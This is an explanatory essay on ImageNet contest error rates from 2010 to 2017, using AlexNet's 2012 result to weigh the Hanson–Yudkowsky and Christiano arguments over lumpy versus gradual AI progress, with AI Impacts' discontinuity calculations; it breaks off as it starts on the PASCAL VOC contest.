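# ImageNet progress as evidence for lumpy AI advances, and what remains of it after counting compute

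## The ImageNet contest and the question it raises

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge was an annual image classification contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. Research teams wrote programs that named an object in a photograph, and the organisers ranked the programs by error rate. In 2012 a program now called AlexNet won with an error rate of about 16%, while its best rivals had rates of about 26%. AlexNet was a deep convolutional network, meaning a many-layered neural network that learns its own image features by applying small filters across the picture. By 2015 the winning error rate had fallen below 5%.

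People who forecast AI also use these error rates. Some read them as evidence that AI advances in large, sudden steps. Others answer that the gains look much less unusual given the hardware and other resources behind them.

### What the contest measured

The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students built at Princeton and then Stanford. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how they built it. They started with WordNet, a database of some 140,000 words, and kept about 22,000 countable nouns. They then searched the web for pictures of each and paid three crowdworkers to check every picture. The finished collection held 14 million images. It attracted little notice when Li presented it in 2009, so she started the contest to create interest in it.

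The contest drew on 1,000 of the categories. Teams received about 1.28 million labelled images on which to train their programs and another 50,000 for checking their own progress. For the final ranking, in the 2011 edition, the organisers used 100,000 further images whose labels they kept back. (Accounts that put the contest set at 1.4 million images are adding the three groups together.)

For each test image a program returned up to five category names, the most confident first. Under the rules that ImageNet (2011) published for the second contest, the error on one image was

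e = min over j of d(lⱼ, g)

where l₁ to l₅ are the five guesses, g is the correct label, and d is 0 when a guess matches the label and 1 when it does not. One correct guess anywhere in the list therefore brings the error on that image to zero. The average over all test images is the top-5 error: the share of images whose correct label is not among a system's five guesses. Top-1 error is stricter, since it counts only the first guess, and it can never be lower than top-5 error for the same program.

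The organisers allowed five guesses because a photograph often shows several things but has only one label. A picture labelled "dog" may also contain a sofa, and they did not want to penalise a program for naming the sofa. They also kept a second score, which penalised a wrong guess less if it was close to the right answer in WordNet's hierarchy. The choice of score made little difference at the top of the 2010 results that ImageNet published, where the winning team had tuned one entry to each score and got top-5 errors of 28.191% and 28.192%. At the other end of the list, one entry was wrong on 98.8% of images, compared with the 99.5% expected from five random guesses among 1,000 categories.

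A team could submit several entries, but the contest had one classification winner a year. The whole record is thus eight numbers.

| Year | Best top-5 error (%) | Fall since the year before (points) | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 | – | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8 | 2.4 | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4 | 9.4 | Deep convolutional network (AlexNet) |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 4.7 | Deep convolutional network |
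| 2014 | 6.7 | 5.0 | Deep convolutional network |
| 2015 | 3.6 | 3.1 | Deep convolutional network |
| 2016 | 3.0 | 0.6 | Deep convolutional network |
| 2017 | 2.3 | 0.7 | Deep convolutional network |

For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts tested five people with no special preparation. Their error rates ran from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The median is rough, since this was a small group of friends and colleagues with no time limit, but by that measure the winners of 2010 and 2011 did worse than a typical beginner and AlexNet did better. Of two annotators who had studied the categories, the better one was wrong on only 5.1% of a sample of 1,500 images. The contest winners passed that mark in 2015, when the winning entry had an error rate of 3.6% on the test images. AI Impacts gives 4.5% for that year, which differs from the table because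 it is the score of a single network on the validation images.

### Hand-designed features and what AlexNet did instead

Before 2012, the leading programs used hand-designed features, which are image descriptions devised by people and passed to a simple classifier. The 2012 entry from Oxford's vision group is a good example, and the team summarizes its stages on the results page of ImageNet (2012).

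The program first cut the photograph into a dense grid of small overlapping patches and described each patch using two fixed recipes. One, called SIFT, recorded the directions in which brightness changed within the patch, and the other recorded simple statistics of colour. The program then compared the patches with 1,024 typical kinds of patch and recorded how they differed from each kind. This produced a list of about 135,000 numbers for each recipe, called a Fisher vector. Finally, a classifier called a linear support vector machine scored the photograph for each of the 1,000 categories by multiplying every number in the list by a learned weight and adding the results. The correct labels of the training images shaped only this last stage, while the earlier stages, which determined what the program could register about a picture, came from the researchers' ideas about edges, texture and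 colour.

Teams improved on this approach by adding kinds of descriptor, using more numbers per image and combining the scores better. The runner-up in 2012, a group mostly from the University of Tokyo, used four kinds of descriptor. Summing the classifiers' scores gave an error of 27.0%, and weighting them reduced it to 26.2%. A joint team from Xerox's European research centre and the French institute INRIA cut its error from 33.4% to 27.1% by going from about 64,000 numbers per image to about a million. But the top three teams using hand-designed features finished within a percentage point of one another in 2012, and none of them beat the winning score from 2011.

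In her memoir, quoted by Understanding AI, Li writes that the 2010 winner was only a slight improvement on existing work, and that the 2011 winner improved very little on the 2010 result. She began to wonder whether the dataset was too hard for the algorithms of the day.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built AlexNet and entered it under the team name SuperVision. It took in the raw red, green and blue values of the pixels, with no recipe for describing patches, and passed them through eight layers of adjustable weights. The first five layers were convolutional, meaning that each slid a set of small filters across its input and produced a map for each filter showing where its pattern occurred. The next layer applied its own filters to those maps, so later layers could detect arrangements of simpler patterns. After some of these layers, the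 network kept only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, a step called max-pooling. The last three layers, in which every unit was connected to every unit in the layer before, turned the result into a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

The filters started as random numbers. For each batch of training images, the training procedure worked backwards from the final layer, calculating whether a small increase in each weight would make the correct label more or less probable. It then adjusted each weight slightly in the direction that made the correct label more probable. The labels therefore shaped the features as well as the classifier, which is the essential difference from the Oxford program. The network had 60 million weights, enough to memorise peculiarities of the training images that would be useless on new ones. To reduce this risk, the team used dropout, then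 quite a new technique, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that no unit can rely too heavily on particular others. Training took about a week on two graphics processors.

Most of this design was old. Yann LeCun had developed convolutional networks about twenty years earlier to read handwritten digits, and according to Understanding AI, AlexNet's architecture differed little from that of his 1990s networks. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights. AlexNet had eight layers and a thousand times as many weights, and this difference in scale matters a good deal to the argument over what the 2012 result shows.

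Writers quote AlexNet's error as either 16.4% or 15.3%, and both figures are correct. ImageNet's 2012 results list two entries by the team. One used only the contest's training images and scored 16.422%. The other added images from ImageNet's much larger autumn 2011 release and scored 15.315%, the best result of the year and the one the team tended to cite. The table above uses the first figure because it separates the method from the additional data, which makes it fairer to compare across years. AlexNet led the runner-up by about ten percentage points on either figure.

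The gap was even wider on a harder task in the same year's contest, which required a program to draw a box around the object as well as name it. The Toronto team's error was 34.2% with the supplied data, and the best rival's was 50.0%. Li's first reaction was disbelief, because she and most of her colleagues had thought neural networks were outdated. When Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence that October, LeCun stood up in the audience and called it a turning point for the field.

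### The exchange of November 2019

Seven years later, the same result came up in a discussion of how AI progresses in general. In a post dated 13 November 2019, Bergal (2019) introduced an interview that she and Robert Long had conducted with Robin Hanson for AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought human-level AI was at least a century away and doubted that its risks deserved as much attention as futurists were giving them. He based much of his case on what he calls lumpiness.

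*Lumpiness* is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. A field that owes half of a century's gains to one discovery is very lumpy. There is no agreed threshold for calling a field lumpy, and some advances are always bigger than others, so the argument is about whether AI is unusually lumpy. Forecasters care because lumpy progress gives less warning, since a system could become far more capable before anyone had seen the intermediate stages. A single team that makes a large enough advance could also get far ahead of all the others.

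On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson traced the dispute back about a decade, to a debate with his former co-blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had since cited AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that discarded human knowledge of the game and played better as a result, as evidence that AI advances are lumpy. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson wanted to see examples of big, lumpy innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance, and thought they might change his view of intelligence.

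A commenter under the post asked whether Hanson would count progress in image recognition and machine translation as outside-view evidence for lumpiness. The commenter said that performance on ImageNet had improved by more than ten percentage points in four years, mostly because researchers had scaled up one type of neural network. This understates the improvement in the contest, where the winning error fell by 22 points between 2011 and 2015. The commenter added that most AI researchers would probably not have predicted such rapid progress, but conceded that Hanson might think the example gave too much weight to a simple form of perception.

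The reply was presumably Hanson's, since the questions in the thread were addressed to him. Its first point was that progress on these tasks "looks much less of a trend deviation" when scaled against the hardware and other resources devoted to them. Its second was that every large area contains subareas that happen to progress faster than the rest, so one has to judge how large the fast subarea is and whether that size is unusual.

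The commenter appealed to the *outside view*, which means forecasting from the record of similar past cases rather than from a model of how this case works. For example, someone might estimate the length of a building project from how long the last ten such projects took. A forecaster who applies the outside view to AI treats the ImageNet record as one past case among others and asks how often such cases contain a big jump.

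A *trend break* is any departure from the earlier trend, either a step or a slope change. A *step* is a one-time jump above the old trend, measured in years of progress at the old rate. For example, an error rate that has been falling by two points a year takes a step if it drops ten points in a single year and then goes back to falling by two. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity similarly and gives the example of computer chess, where a jump in 2007 was worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. A *slope change* is a lasting change in the rate of progress, as when an error rate that has been falling by two points a year starts falling by five a year. Unlike a step, a slope change gives observers some time to notice that the old rate no longer holds.

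The reply relied on *resource normalisation*, which means comparing gains with the inputs spent to get them, such as compute, data, money or researchers. A farm that doubles its harvest after doubling its land has not become more productive per hectare. On this view, the error rates in the table are little evidence for or against lumpiness until someone measures the inputs behind them. The reply named hardware as the first input to count but gave no figures for any input.

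## Two readings of the same result

Hanson and the commenter who questioned him in 2019 disagreed about what sort of event ImageNet's error rates reflect, not about the rates themselves. Their exchange was only a few paragraphs long, and most of the reasoning behind the two positions comes from a longer dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, much of which was about programs that play the board game Go.

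### The lumpy reading

The 2019 commenter supplied the facts about ImageNet, and Yudkowsky's writing on Go supplies reasons for thinking that such facts matter. Put together, they make this argument:

1. The winning error fell far faster than before, by 9.4 points in 2012 after a fall of 2.4 points in 2011.
2. One family of methods was responsible, since every winner from 2012 onwards was a deep convolutional network.
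3. A small team outside the leading approach produced the result.
4. The feature engineering that rival teams had accumulated lost its value within about a year.
5. Most experts had not predicted any of this.

On this reading, a large share of the progress in a central field of AI came in a single step, from one team and with little warning. If that can happen in image recognition, where capable groups were competing on a public test, it can happen elsewhere in AI, perhaps with much larger effects.

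The contest records support the claims about the speed of the fall, the method and the team, but the claim about a single family of methods depends on how one counts. AlexNet accounts for 9.4 of the 22.2 points by which the winning error fell between 2011 and 2015. Other teams gained the remaining 12.8 points over the next three contests with larger and better designed networks. The 2015 winner, a residual network (ResNet), had 152 layers according to AI Impacts, compared with AlexNet's eight. Counting all deep convolutional networks as one advance gives a single enormous lump in these years, while counting each winning network separately gives one large advance and three smaller ones.

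The claim that the rivals' feature engineering lost its value within a year is harder to confirm. No program built on hand-designed features won after 2011, which fits the claim. But a list of winners doesn't show how quickly the losing teams changed their methods, and a losing method can still be useful where labelled images or graphics processors are scarce. The old approach also made no progress on the winning score between 2011 and 2012, so AlexNet may have made obsolete work that was already yielding very little.

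The evidence that experts were surprised comes mostly from people looking back. Li described her disbelief in a memoir. The 2019 commenter said only that most researchers would probably not have predicted such progress. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 431*, recalls from his time as a technology journalist thirteen years earlier that the result "blew the competition away". LeCun made his remark in Florence in October 2012, but he too had already seen the result. A forecast written down before the contest would be much better evidence, because people can misremember what they or others expected. For example, Yudkowsky once recalled that skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. A reader who checked two public forecasting sites found 65% on one and 64% on the other, though Yudkowsky may have had another source in mind.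 The surprise of 2012 was probably real, at least among computer vision researchers, but nobody has measured it against forecasts recorded beforehand.

### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and Hanson began arguing in 2008 about whether a single AI system could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they call "foom". Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. A later summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes Hanson as expecting gradual change over decades, with each invention making the next possible, as in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected the rise from roughly human-like AI to superintelligence to take between a few hours and a few years.

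In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had trained partly on games between human experts and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero had a single network and learned only by playing against itself. It surpassed the best human players after three days and became the strongest version yet.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side, and his reasons correspond closely to the lumpy reading of ImageNet. One reason was that DeepMind discarded the opening sequences and tactics that players had built up over centuries, and got a better program. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, such accumulated knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains, because any AI system would need a great deal of it in every field. The equivalent in the ImageNet contest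 was the stock of recipes for describing edges, texture and colour, which AlexNet did not use.

He also pointed to DeepMind's lead. As Yudkowsky described Hanson's view, a laboratory should not get far ahead of the others, because it depends on components that many other companies develop. Yet AlphaGo Zero was simple, and if nobody else could build it, Yudkowsky wrote, the reason was either Google's custom chips or DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas such as ResNets, the type of network that had won the ImageNet contest in 2015.

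His remaining point was that Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human in about two years. Yudkowsky's original case for foom relied on AI systems that improve themselves, but here people had obtained a very fast gain just by improving and simplifying a design. He admitted that he had not foreseen AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains. He also granted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice games. ImageNet differs in this last respect, since AlexNet needed more than a million photographs that people had labelled.

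Hanson replied that computer science has produced many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks. For example, computers sort lists better than people do, and linear regression makes better predictions from data. AlphaGo Zero was, or contained, another such tool, and he expected more to follow. But programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and spend most of their effort managing the complexity. He accepted that architecture, the overall design of a system, can matter a lot within one simple tool, but not that it matters nearly as much in a system with abilities as broad as the world economy's. So he thought one more simple tool was little evidence either way. He added that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

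A commenter under Hanson's reply thought Hanson was undercounting such cases. The same techniques had already transformed image recognition and programs that play Atari video games, so AlphaGo Zero was perhaps the third or fourth case and looked like part of a pattern. Another commenter answered that the pattern would have to continue at higher levels, with each new simple method absorbing the complicated systems built on the last one. Otherwise researchers would soon be back to adding parts and handling special cases, as in ordinary software. In a later comment under Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of the argument also fitted OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, because a simple standard design with a great deal of computing power had beaten many specialised programs. His example supports a continuing pattern, but it also involves computing power, which the opposing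 reading emphasises.

### The ordinary reading

The opposing argument treats 2012 as the kind of event that occurs now and then in any technology. Hanson provides its general premises, and other writers provide the history of AlexNet's design:

1. Most of the value of innovation comes from many small gains, in computer science as elsewhere.
2. A big idea needs many complementary small ones before it works, and this spreads out its effects.
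3. Even a smooth technology series has some jumps.
4. The main ideas behind AlexNet dated from the 1980s, and the Toronto team joined them to new hardware and data.
5. Part of any gain in performance comes from greater inputs, so a fair comparison has to take those inputs into account.

The 2012 result looks like one of the larger gains in an ordinary mix of large and small ones, and it gives little reason to think AI progress is lumpier than progress in other technologies.

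Hanson made the general case in his interview with AI Impacts. His example of a smooth series was the speed or energy efficiency of the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800. He said the graph has visible jumps, but the biggest ones make up a small fraction of the total improvement. He therefore readily called AlphaGo a lump. In his view, it fit the lumpiness of the previous 70 years of computing, even though it contradicted the idea that every team makes equal progress all the time.

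A commenter on Hanson's earlier post about the original AlphaGo gave a case with more detailed figures. A program had recently beaten the human champions at the board game Arimaa for the first time, and a paper broke down the program's improvement over the preceding year. It had gained about 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. A couple of changes were worth 80 points each, a few were worth between 25 and 35, and many others were small. The two biggest changes therefore accounted for about 40% of the gain, and the rest for about 60%. Someone who saw only the victory might have assumed that a single discovery caused it.

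Hanson also told AI Impacts what would change his mind. As a former AI researcher, he had noticed that papers often credited a system's success to its architecture when it was usually due to the amount of work put into the details. He proposed varying architecture and effort separately to see how much each contributes. A better architecture that improves performance by 10% is worth having but won't put anyone far ahead, while one that improves it by a factor of 10 or 100 could let one team suddenly pull far ahead of the others.

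The 2012 contest is a rough version of that experiment. The best program using hand-designed features made 1.6 times as many errors as AlexNet, a gap well above Hanson's 10% but well below a factor of 10. But the teams differed in computing power as well as architecture, and the gap may be much larger or smaller on another measure.

The part of the argument most specific to ImageNet is that AlexNet's ideas were old. Convolutional networks and backpropagation, AlexNet's training procedure, were both in use in the 1980s. The essay *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* argues that LeCun would easily have recognised AlexNet's architecture and training method in 1989. It leans towards crediting the leap to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives larger, and to the people who built the image search engine and the crowdwork platform that Li's group used to label the photographs.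 A comment on *revisiting algorithmic progress* claims that residual networks, the type that won in 2015, also date from 1989, but that nobody could use them then.

The 2012 result still depended on more than hardware. Dropout was new, and someone had to get a network with 60 million weights to train successfully on two graphics processors. A commenter in the discussion *Implementing old methods more vigorously* argues that researchers' time and expertise have limited AI progress for most of the past 15 years. The commenter says that if money for chips had been the limit, the richest organisations would own all the best models, whereas companies with the right researchers have usually found the money. On this account, the skill to make an idea work can be rare even when the idea is old and public.

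The claim that complementary ideas smooth out progress holds only if each idea improves the result a little when it arrives. If all of them are necessary, the result doesn't improve until the last one is in place. A reader of Hanson's blog gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, which required many small improvements. None of them produced any explosive yield by itself, but together they took the yield from zero to the equivalent of 22,000 tons of TNT. AlexNet fell between these two patterns. It depended on a large labelled dataset, fast graphics processors and a way to stop the network from memorising its training images. Each of these was also useful for other purposes, but their combined effect on the ImageNet error appeared in a single year.

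### Three meanings of a lump

Some of the disagreement arises because "lump" can mean a new idea, a jump in performance or one team's lead over the others. These often occur together, but they don't have to, as three of the cases above illustrate.

| Case | New idea | Jump in performance | One team's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Modest: most of the design was over twenty years old | Large: error fell by 9.4 points in a year | About ten points, for one contest |
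| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Disputed: a simpler design that used existing kinds of network | Large: years ahead of the earlier trend | Large, in Yudkowsky's view |
| First nuclear bomb, 1945 | Many separate advances | Extreme: from no yield to 22 kilotons | Several years for the United States |

The distinction weakens the argument from the age of AlexNet's ideas. That argument shows that 2012 was not much of a lump in new ideas, but Yudkowsky's position does not depend on a new idea. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, Yudkowsky said that the original AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go performance. He argued that a system may have 19 of the 20 insights that its successor has without achieving 95% of the successor's results. If he is right, old ideas make the problem worse for forecasters,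 who can study every component in advance and still fail to see the jump coming.

New ideas can also appear without any jump in performance. LeCun's digit-reading networks did not take over image recognition when he introduced them. If the idea was the lump, it came more than twenty years before the fall in ImageNet error.

Hanson objects mainly to the belief that one team will find a lump big enough to put it far ahead. He expects AI to change the world quickly once it can replace most workers, but he expects many systems of similar ability to share in that change. The Toronto team's lead after its 2012 win was brief. The team published its design in conference proceedings the same year, and another team won the 2013 contest with a network of the same type and a lower error rate. AlexNet is therefore better evidence for sudden jumps in performance than for lasting leads, although a laboratory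 that kept its methods secret might stay ahead longer.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who succeeded Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress, agrees that there have been jumps. In another 2021 discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky considered how far ahead of its time AlphaGo Zero was. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year and that AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points better than the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He attributed at least two of those years to more computing power during play and thought the ratings exaggerated the difference, but his best guess was still about ten years.

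He explained such cases by distinguishing innovation from industry. A new approach can produce surprising results when few people are working on it, and he named AlexNet as the leading example of a prototype that changed people's views very quickly. As money and people arrive, the easy improvements run out and progress becomes more predictable. By 2021 he thought deep learning was behaving like a typical growing industry. On this view, the 2012 result was a real jump, but it happened in an early stage of the field that has since ended.

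One participant in the forum debate on these exchanges objected that the prediction depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. Before the Wright brothers, many people were working on flight, but few on heavier-than-air aircraft. The same problem arises with ImageNet, because in 2012 many people were working on image recognition, but few on neural networks for recognising photographs. The participant then imagined a future "Technology X" that would bring a kink in AI progress comparable to the start of deep learning. Gradualists could always say afterwards that Technology X had been an uncrowded field, so even a large surprise would not count against their theory.

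Christiano answered that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a large field, people notice it and invest in it well before it catches up, which gives some warning, but in a small field they may ignore it until it is ahead. He thought it unlikely that AI would look fairly different within five years but reasonably likely within twenty. AlexNet fits this pattern only if image recognition in 2012 counts as a small field. Convolutional networks had been used to read digits for two decades, but the Toronto team beat its rivals by ten points the first time it entered the contest.

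### Where the readings part

Evidence can help to decide between the two readings on five questions:

1. **Was 2012 a step or a change of slope?** The later error rates should show whether progress went back to its old rate after AlexNet or stayed faster.
2. **What does compute explain about the 2012 result?** If AlexNet did about as well as its extra computing power would lead one to expect, little of the jump is left for the method to explain.
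3. **Were efficiency gains after 2012 steady?** *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Regular gains in efficiency would favour the ordinary reading, and a few large ones would favour the lumpy reading.
4. **Was the surge in resources a cause or a consequence?** If AlexNet's success attracted the money and hardware that came afterwards, then subtracting those resources also removes part of the effect of the lump.
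5. **How much can one benchmark show?** Forecasters chose ImageNet as an example because its progress was so striking. Hanson thinks a single large event should change estimates of lumpiness very little, and he would rather compare how citations are distributed across whole fields.

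## Was 2012 a step or a change of slope?

The results up to 2015 fit a slope change better than a step, because the winning error kept falling faster after AlexNet than it had before. AI Impacts looked only for a step and found one equal to three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, which fell short of its own standard for a discontinuity. That finding depends heavily on the choice of scale and on a single result from 2011.

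### How AI Impacts measures a jump

The procedure in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts an advance into years, so that it works for ships as well as for image classifiers:

1. Take the results from before the advance and judge whether they follow a straight line or an exponential curve.
2. Calculate the average yearly progress between the first and last of those results.
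3. Divide the new advance by that yearly progress. This gives the number of years the advance would have taken at the old rate.
4. Subtract the number of years that actually passed.

In symbols, the size of the discontinuity is

D = (x₁ − x₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀)

where x₁ is the new result, x₀ is the result before it, t₁ and t₀ are their dates, and r is the old yearly rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units represents 100 years of progress. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

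Because the measure subtracts elapsed time, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once has a discontinuity of zero. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is worth at least ten years and large if it is worth at least a hundred. It also checks whether a jump is "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. When the earlier results are few or irregular, a new result that misses the line through them is not very surprising.

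### The result for AlexNet

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, published in 2020, applies this procedure to the first three contests. On raw error, the calculation is

(25.8 − 16.4) / (28.2 − 25.8) − 1 = 9.4 / 2.4 − 1 ≈ 2.9

AI Impacts repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error and with the reciprocal of the error, which is the average number of images a program classifies per mistake. The table reproduces all three calculations, using natural logarithms. AI Impacts used base 2, but the base cancels out in the division.

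| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain in 2011 | Gain in 2012 | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Natural log of error | 3.34 | 3.25 | 2.80 | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4.1 |
| Images per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts rounds these to 3, 4 and 6 years, all below its ten-year threshold. The Toronto team's other entry, which used additional training images and scored 15.3%, would give about 3.4, 4.9 and 7 years, also below the threshold. For comparison, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten robust discontinuities, across all kinds of technology, that each equaled more than a century of progress at the previous rate.

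### Why the scale matters

Steady progress means something different on each scale. On the raw scale, the error rate falls by the same number of percentage points every year. On the log scale, it falls by the same fraction of the previous year's rate. On the reciprocal scale, the average number of images classified per mistake rises by the same amount every year.

AI Impacts considers the raw scale less plausible than the other two, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is probably easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. Three results can't show which scale is right, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous".

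The raw scale is also nearly useless for this test because no result in 2012, however good, could have counted as substantial on it. The winning error in 2011 was 25.8%, so at 2.4 points a year it would have reached zero in 10.75 years. A program that made no mistakes in 2012 would therefore have arrived 9.75 years early, which is still below the threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

On the other scales, AlexNet could have reached the ten-year threshold. It would have needed an error of about 9.7% on the log scale, or about 13.3% on the reciprocal scale. Its actual error was 16.4%, well above the first figure but only about three points above the second.

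### A trend drawn through two points

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity only when there are at least two earlier results, and exactly two preceded AlexNet. The old rate of progress is therefore the difference between the 2010 and 2011 winners' scores, and a small change in either score has a large effect on the discontinuity. The next table shows the discontinuity if the 2011 winner had scored one point better or worse.

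| Winning error in 2011 | Raw error (years) | Log (years) | Reciprocal (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 26.8% | 6.4 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

With a 2011 score of 26.8%, the raw figure more than doubles and the reciprocal figure passes the threshold. The effect is so strong because a worse score in 2011 makes both the old rate slower and the 2012 improvement larger.

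A one-point difference would not have been unusual. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) lists eleven teams for 2010 but only four for 2011. The 2011 runner-up had an error rate of 31.0%, worse than the 2010 winner's. If the winning team, from Xerox's European research centre, had not entered, the winning error rate would have risen in 2011, and there would have been no earlier rate of progress to compare AlexNet with.

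The Xerox team's results suggest much faster progress before 2012. The team came second in 2010 with an error of 33.6%, then cut it by 7.8 points in a year using hand-designed features. At that rate, the 9.4-point fall in 2012 would have taken about 1.2 years, so it came only about 0.2 years early. This rate overstates how fast the old methods were improving, because the Xerox team was partly catching up with the 2010 winner, but it shows how much the answer depends on whose progress one measures.

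The 2012 results for hand-designed features point the other way. The best had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so the old approach had gained 2.4 points in two years rather than one. At 1.2 points a year, AlexNet's discontinuity is 6.8 years on raw error. The log figure becomes 9.2 years and the reciprocal figure 12.5. These figures are a better guide to where image recognition would have been in 2012 without AlexNet. They don't measure how surprising AlexNet should have been, because a forecaster in 2011 could not have known that the old approach was about to stall.

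AI Impacts' finding that the jump was under ten years is therefore weak evidence for the ordinary reading. The calculations that put the jump above ten years rest on the same few results, so they are also weak evidence against that reading. The size of the jump remains uncertain by a factor of several, and more precise error rates would not reduce that uncertainty.

### What happened after 2012

The later contests are a better test because they show whether progress returned to its old rate. The natural log of the error is convenient here because equal falls in the log mean that winners removed equal shares of the remaining errors. The table takes the winning errors for 2015 (3.57%) and 2017 (2.25%) from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Its last column shows how far each winner was ahead of the 2010–11 trend, extended to later years.

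| Period | Fall in log of error | Share of errors removed | Lead over the old trend (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.09 | 9% | 0 |
| 2011–12 | 0.45 | 36% | 4.1 |
| 2012–13 | 0.34 | 29% | 6.9 |
| 2013–14 | 0.56 | 43% | 12.2 |
| 2014–15 | 0.63 | 47% | 18.2 |
| 2015–16 | 0.17 | 16% | 19.2 |
| 2016–17 | 0.29 | 25% | 21.4 |

The lead over the 2010–11 trend grew every year after 2012, from about four years to 18 by 2015. A single step would have left it at about four. The natural log of the error rate fell by an average of 0.51 a year between 2012 and 2015, slightly more than in 2012 itself and nearly six times the 2010–11 rate. On this scale, AlexNet's year does not stand out from the three that followed and looks like the first year of a faster trend.

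AI Impacts' method is not designed to detect this. It compares each new result with the trend up to that point, and after two unusually fast results in a row it generally starts a new trend. Later winners would look normal against the new, faster rate. No single year in the table adds as much as ten years to the lead, so a field can end up nearly two decades ahead of its old trend without a substantial discontinuity.

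The size of the 2012 step depends on the scale. Raw error fell by 9.4 points that year and then by an average of 4.3 points a year until 2015, compared with 2.4 points before AlexNet, which looks like a step followed by a smaller change of slope. On the reciprocal scale, winners added 2.2 images per mistake in 2012, then 2.4, 6.4 and 13.1 in the next three years, so progress kept accelerating and 2012 was the slowest of the four. But on all three scales, every year from 2013 to 2015 was faster than 2011, so the evidence for a lasting change of rate does not depend on the scale.

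This conclusion is also less sensitive to the 2011 score. With a winning error of 24.8% that year, the old log rate would be 0.13, and the average for 2012–15 would still be about four times as fast. Even the Xerox team's improvement between 2010 and 2011 was a fall of only 0.26 in log error, about half the later average.

The rest of the field improved too. Russakovsky and colleagues list 18 teams in the 2013 classification task, nine of which beat AlexNet's 16.4% error. The median team's error fell from about 27% in 2012 to about 18% in 2013. The vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks, so many groups could pass AlexNet's score within a year once they adopted its approach. Some of the speed of later progress may reflect the number of competitors. Across all tasks, 24 teams took part in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and the best of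 many attempts tends to be better than the best of a few.

Yearly results can't distinguish rapid, smooth progress from a series of annual steps. The 2013 winner, the company Clarifai, averaged several large networks, while the 2014 winner, Google's GoogLeNet, had a new architecture that was deeper and wider. If each winning network from 2012 to 2015 is counted separately, there were four steps in a row.

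For a forecaster, though, a run of steps at regular intervals is much like a slope. After the 2013 contest, extending the average log rate of the previous two years would have given a forecast of 7.9% for 2014 and 5.3% for 2015. Extending the old rate from the 2013 score would have given 10.7% and 9.8%. The actual results were 6.7% and 3.6%, so the new rate gave a much better forecast but still underestimated the improvement. AlexNet came with little warning, but by 2013 two years of results were enough to show a faster rate of progress, which continued through 2015.

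### A longer record: PASCAL VOC

The ImageNet contest began only two years before AlexNet, so an older contest would give a better estimate of the earlier rate of progress. The best candidate is the PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) contest, which ran from 2005, according to AI Impacts, to 2012. It covered 20 everyday classes, such as aeroplane, bottle and horse. In the classification task, a program judged whether a picture contained an object of a given class. In the detection task, it also had to draw a box around each object.

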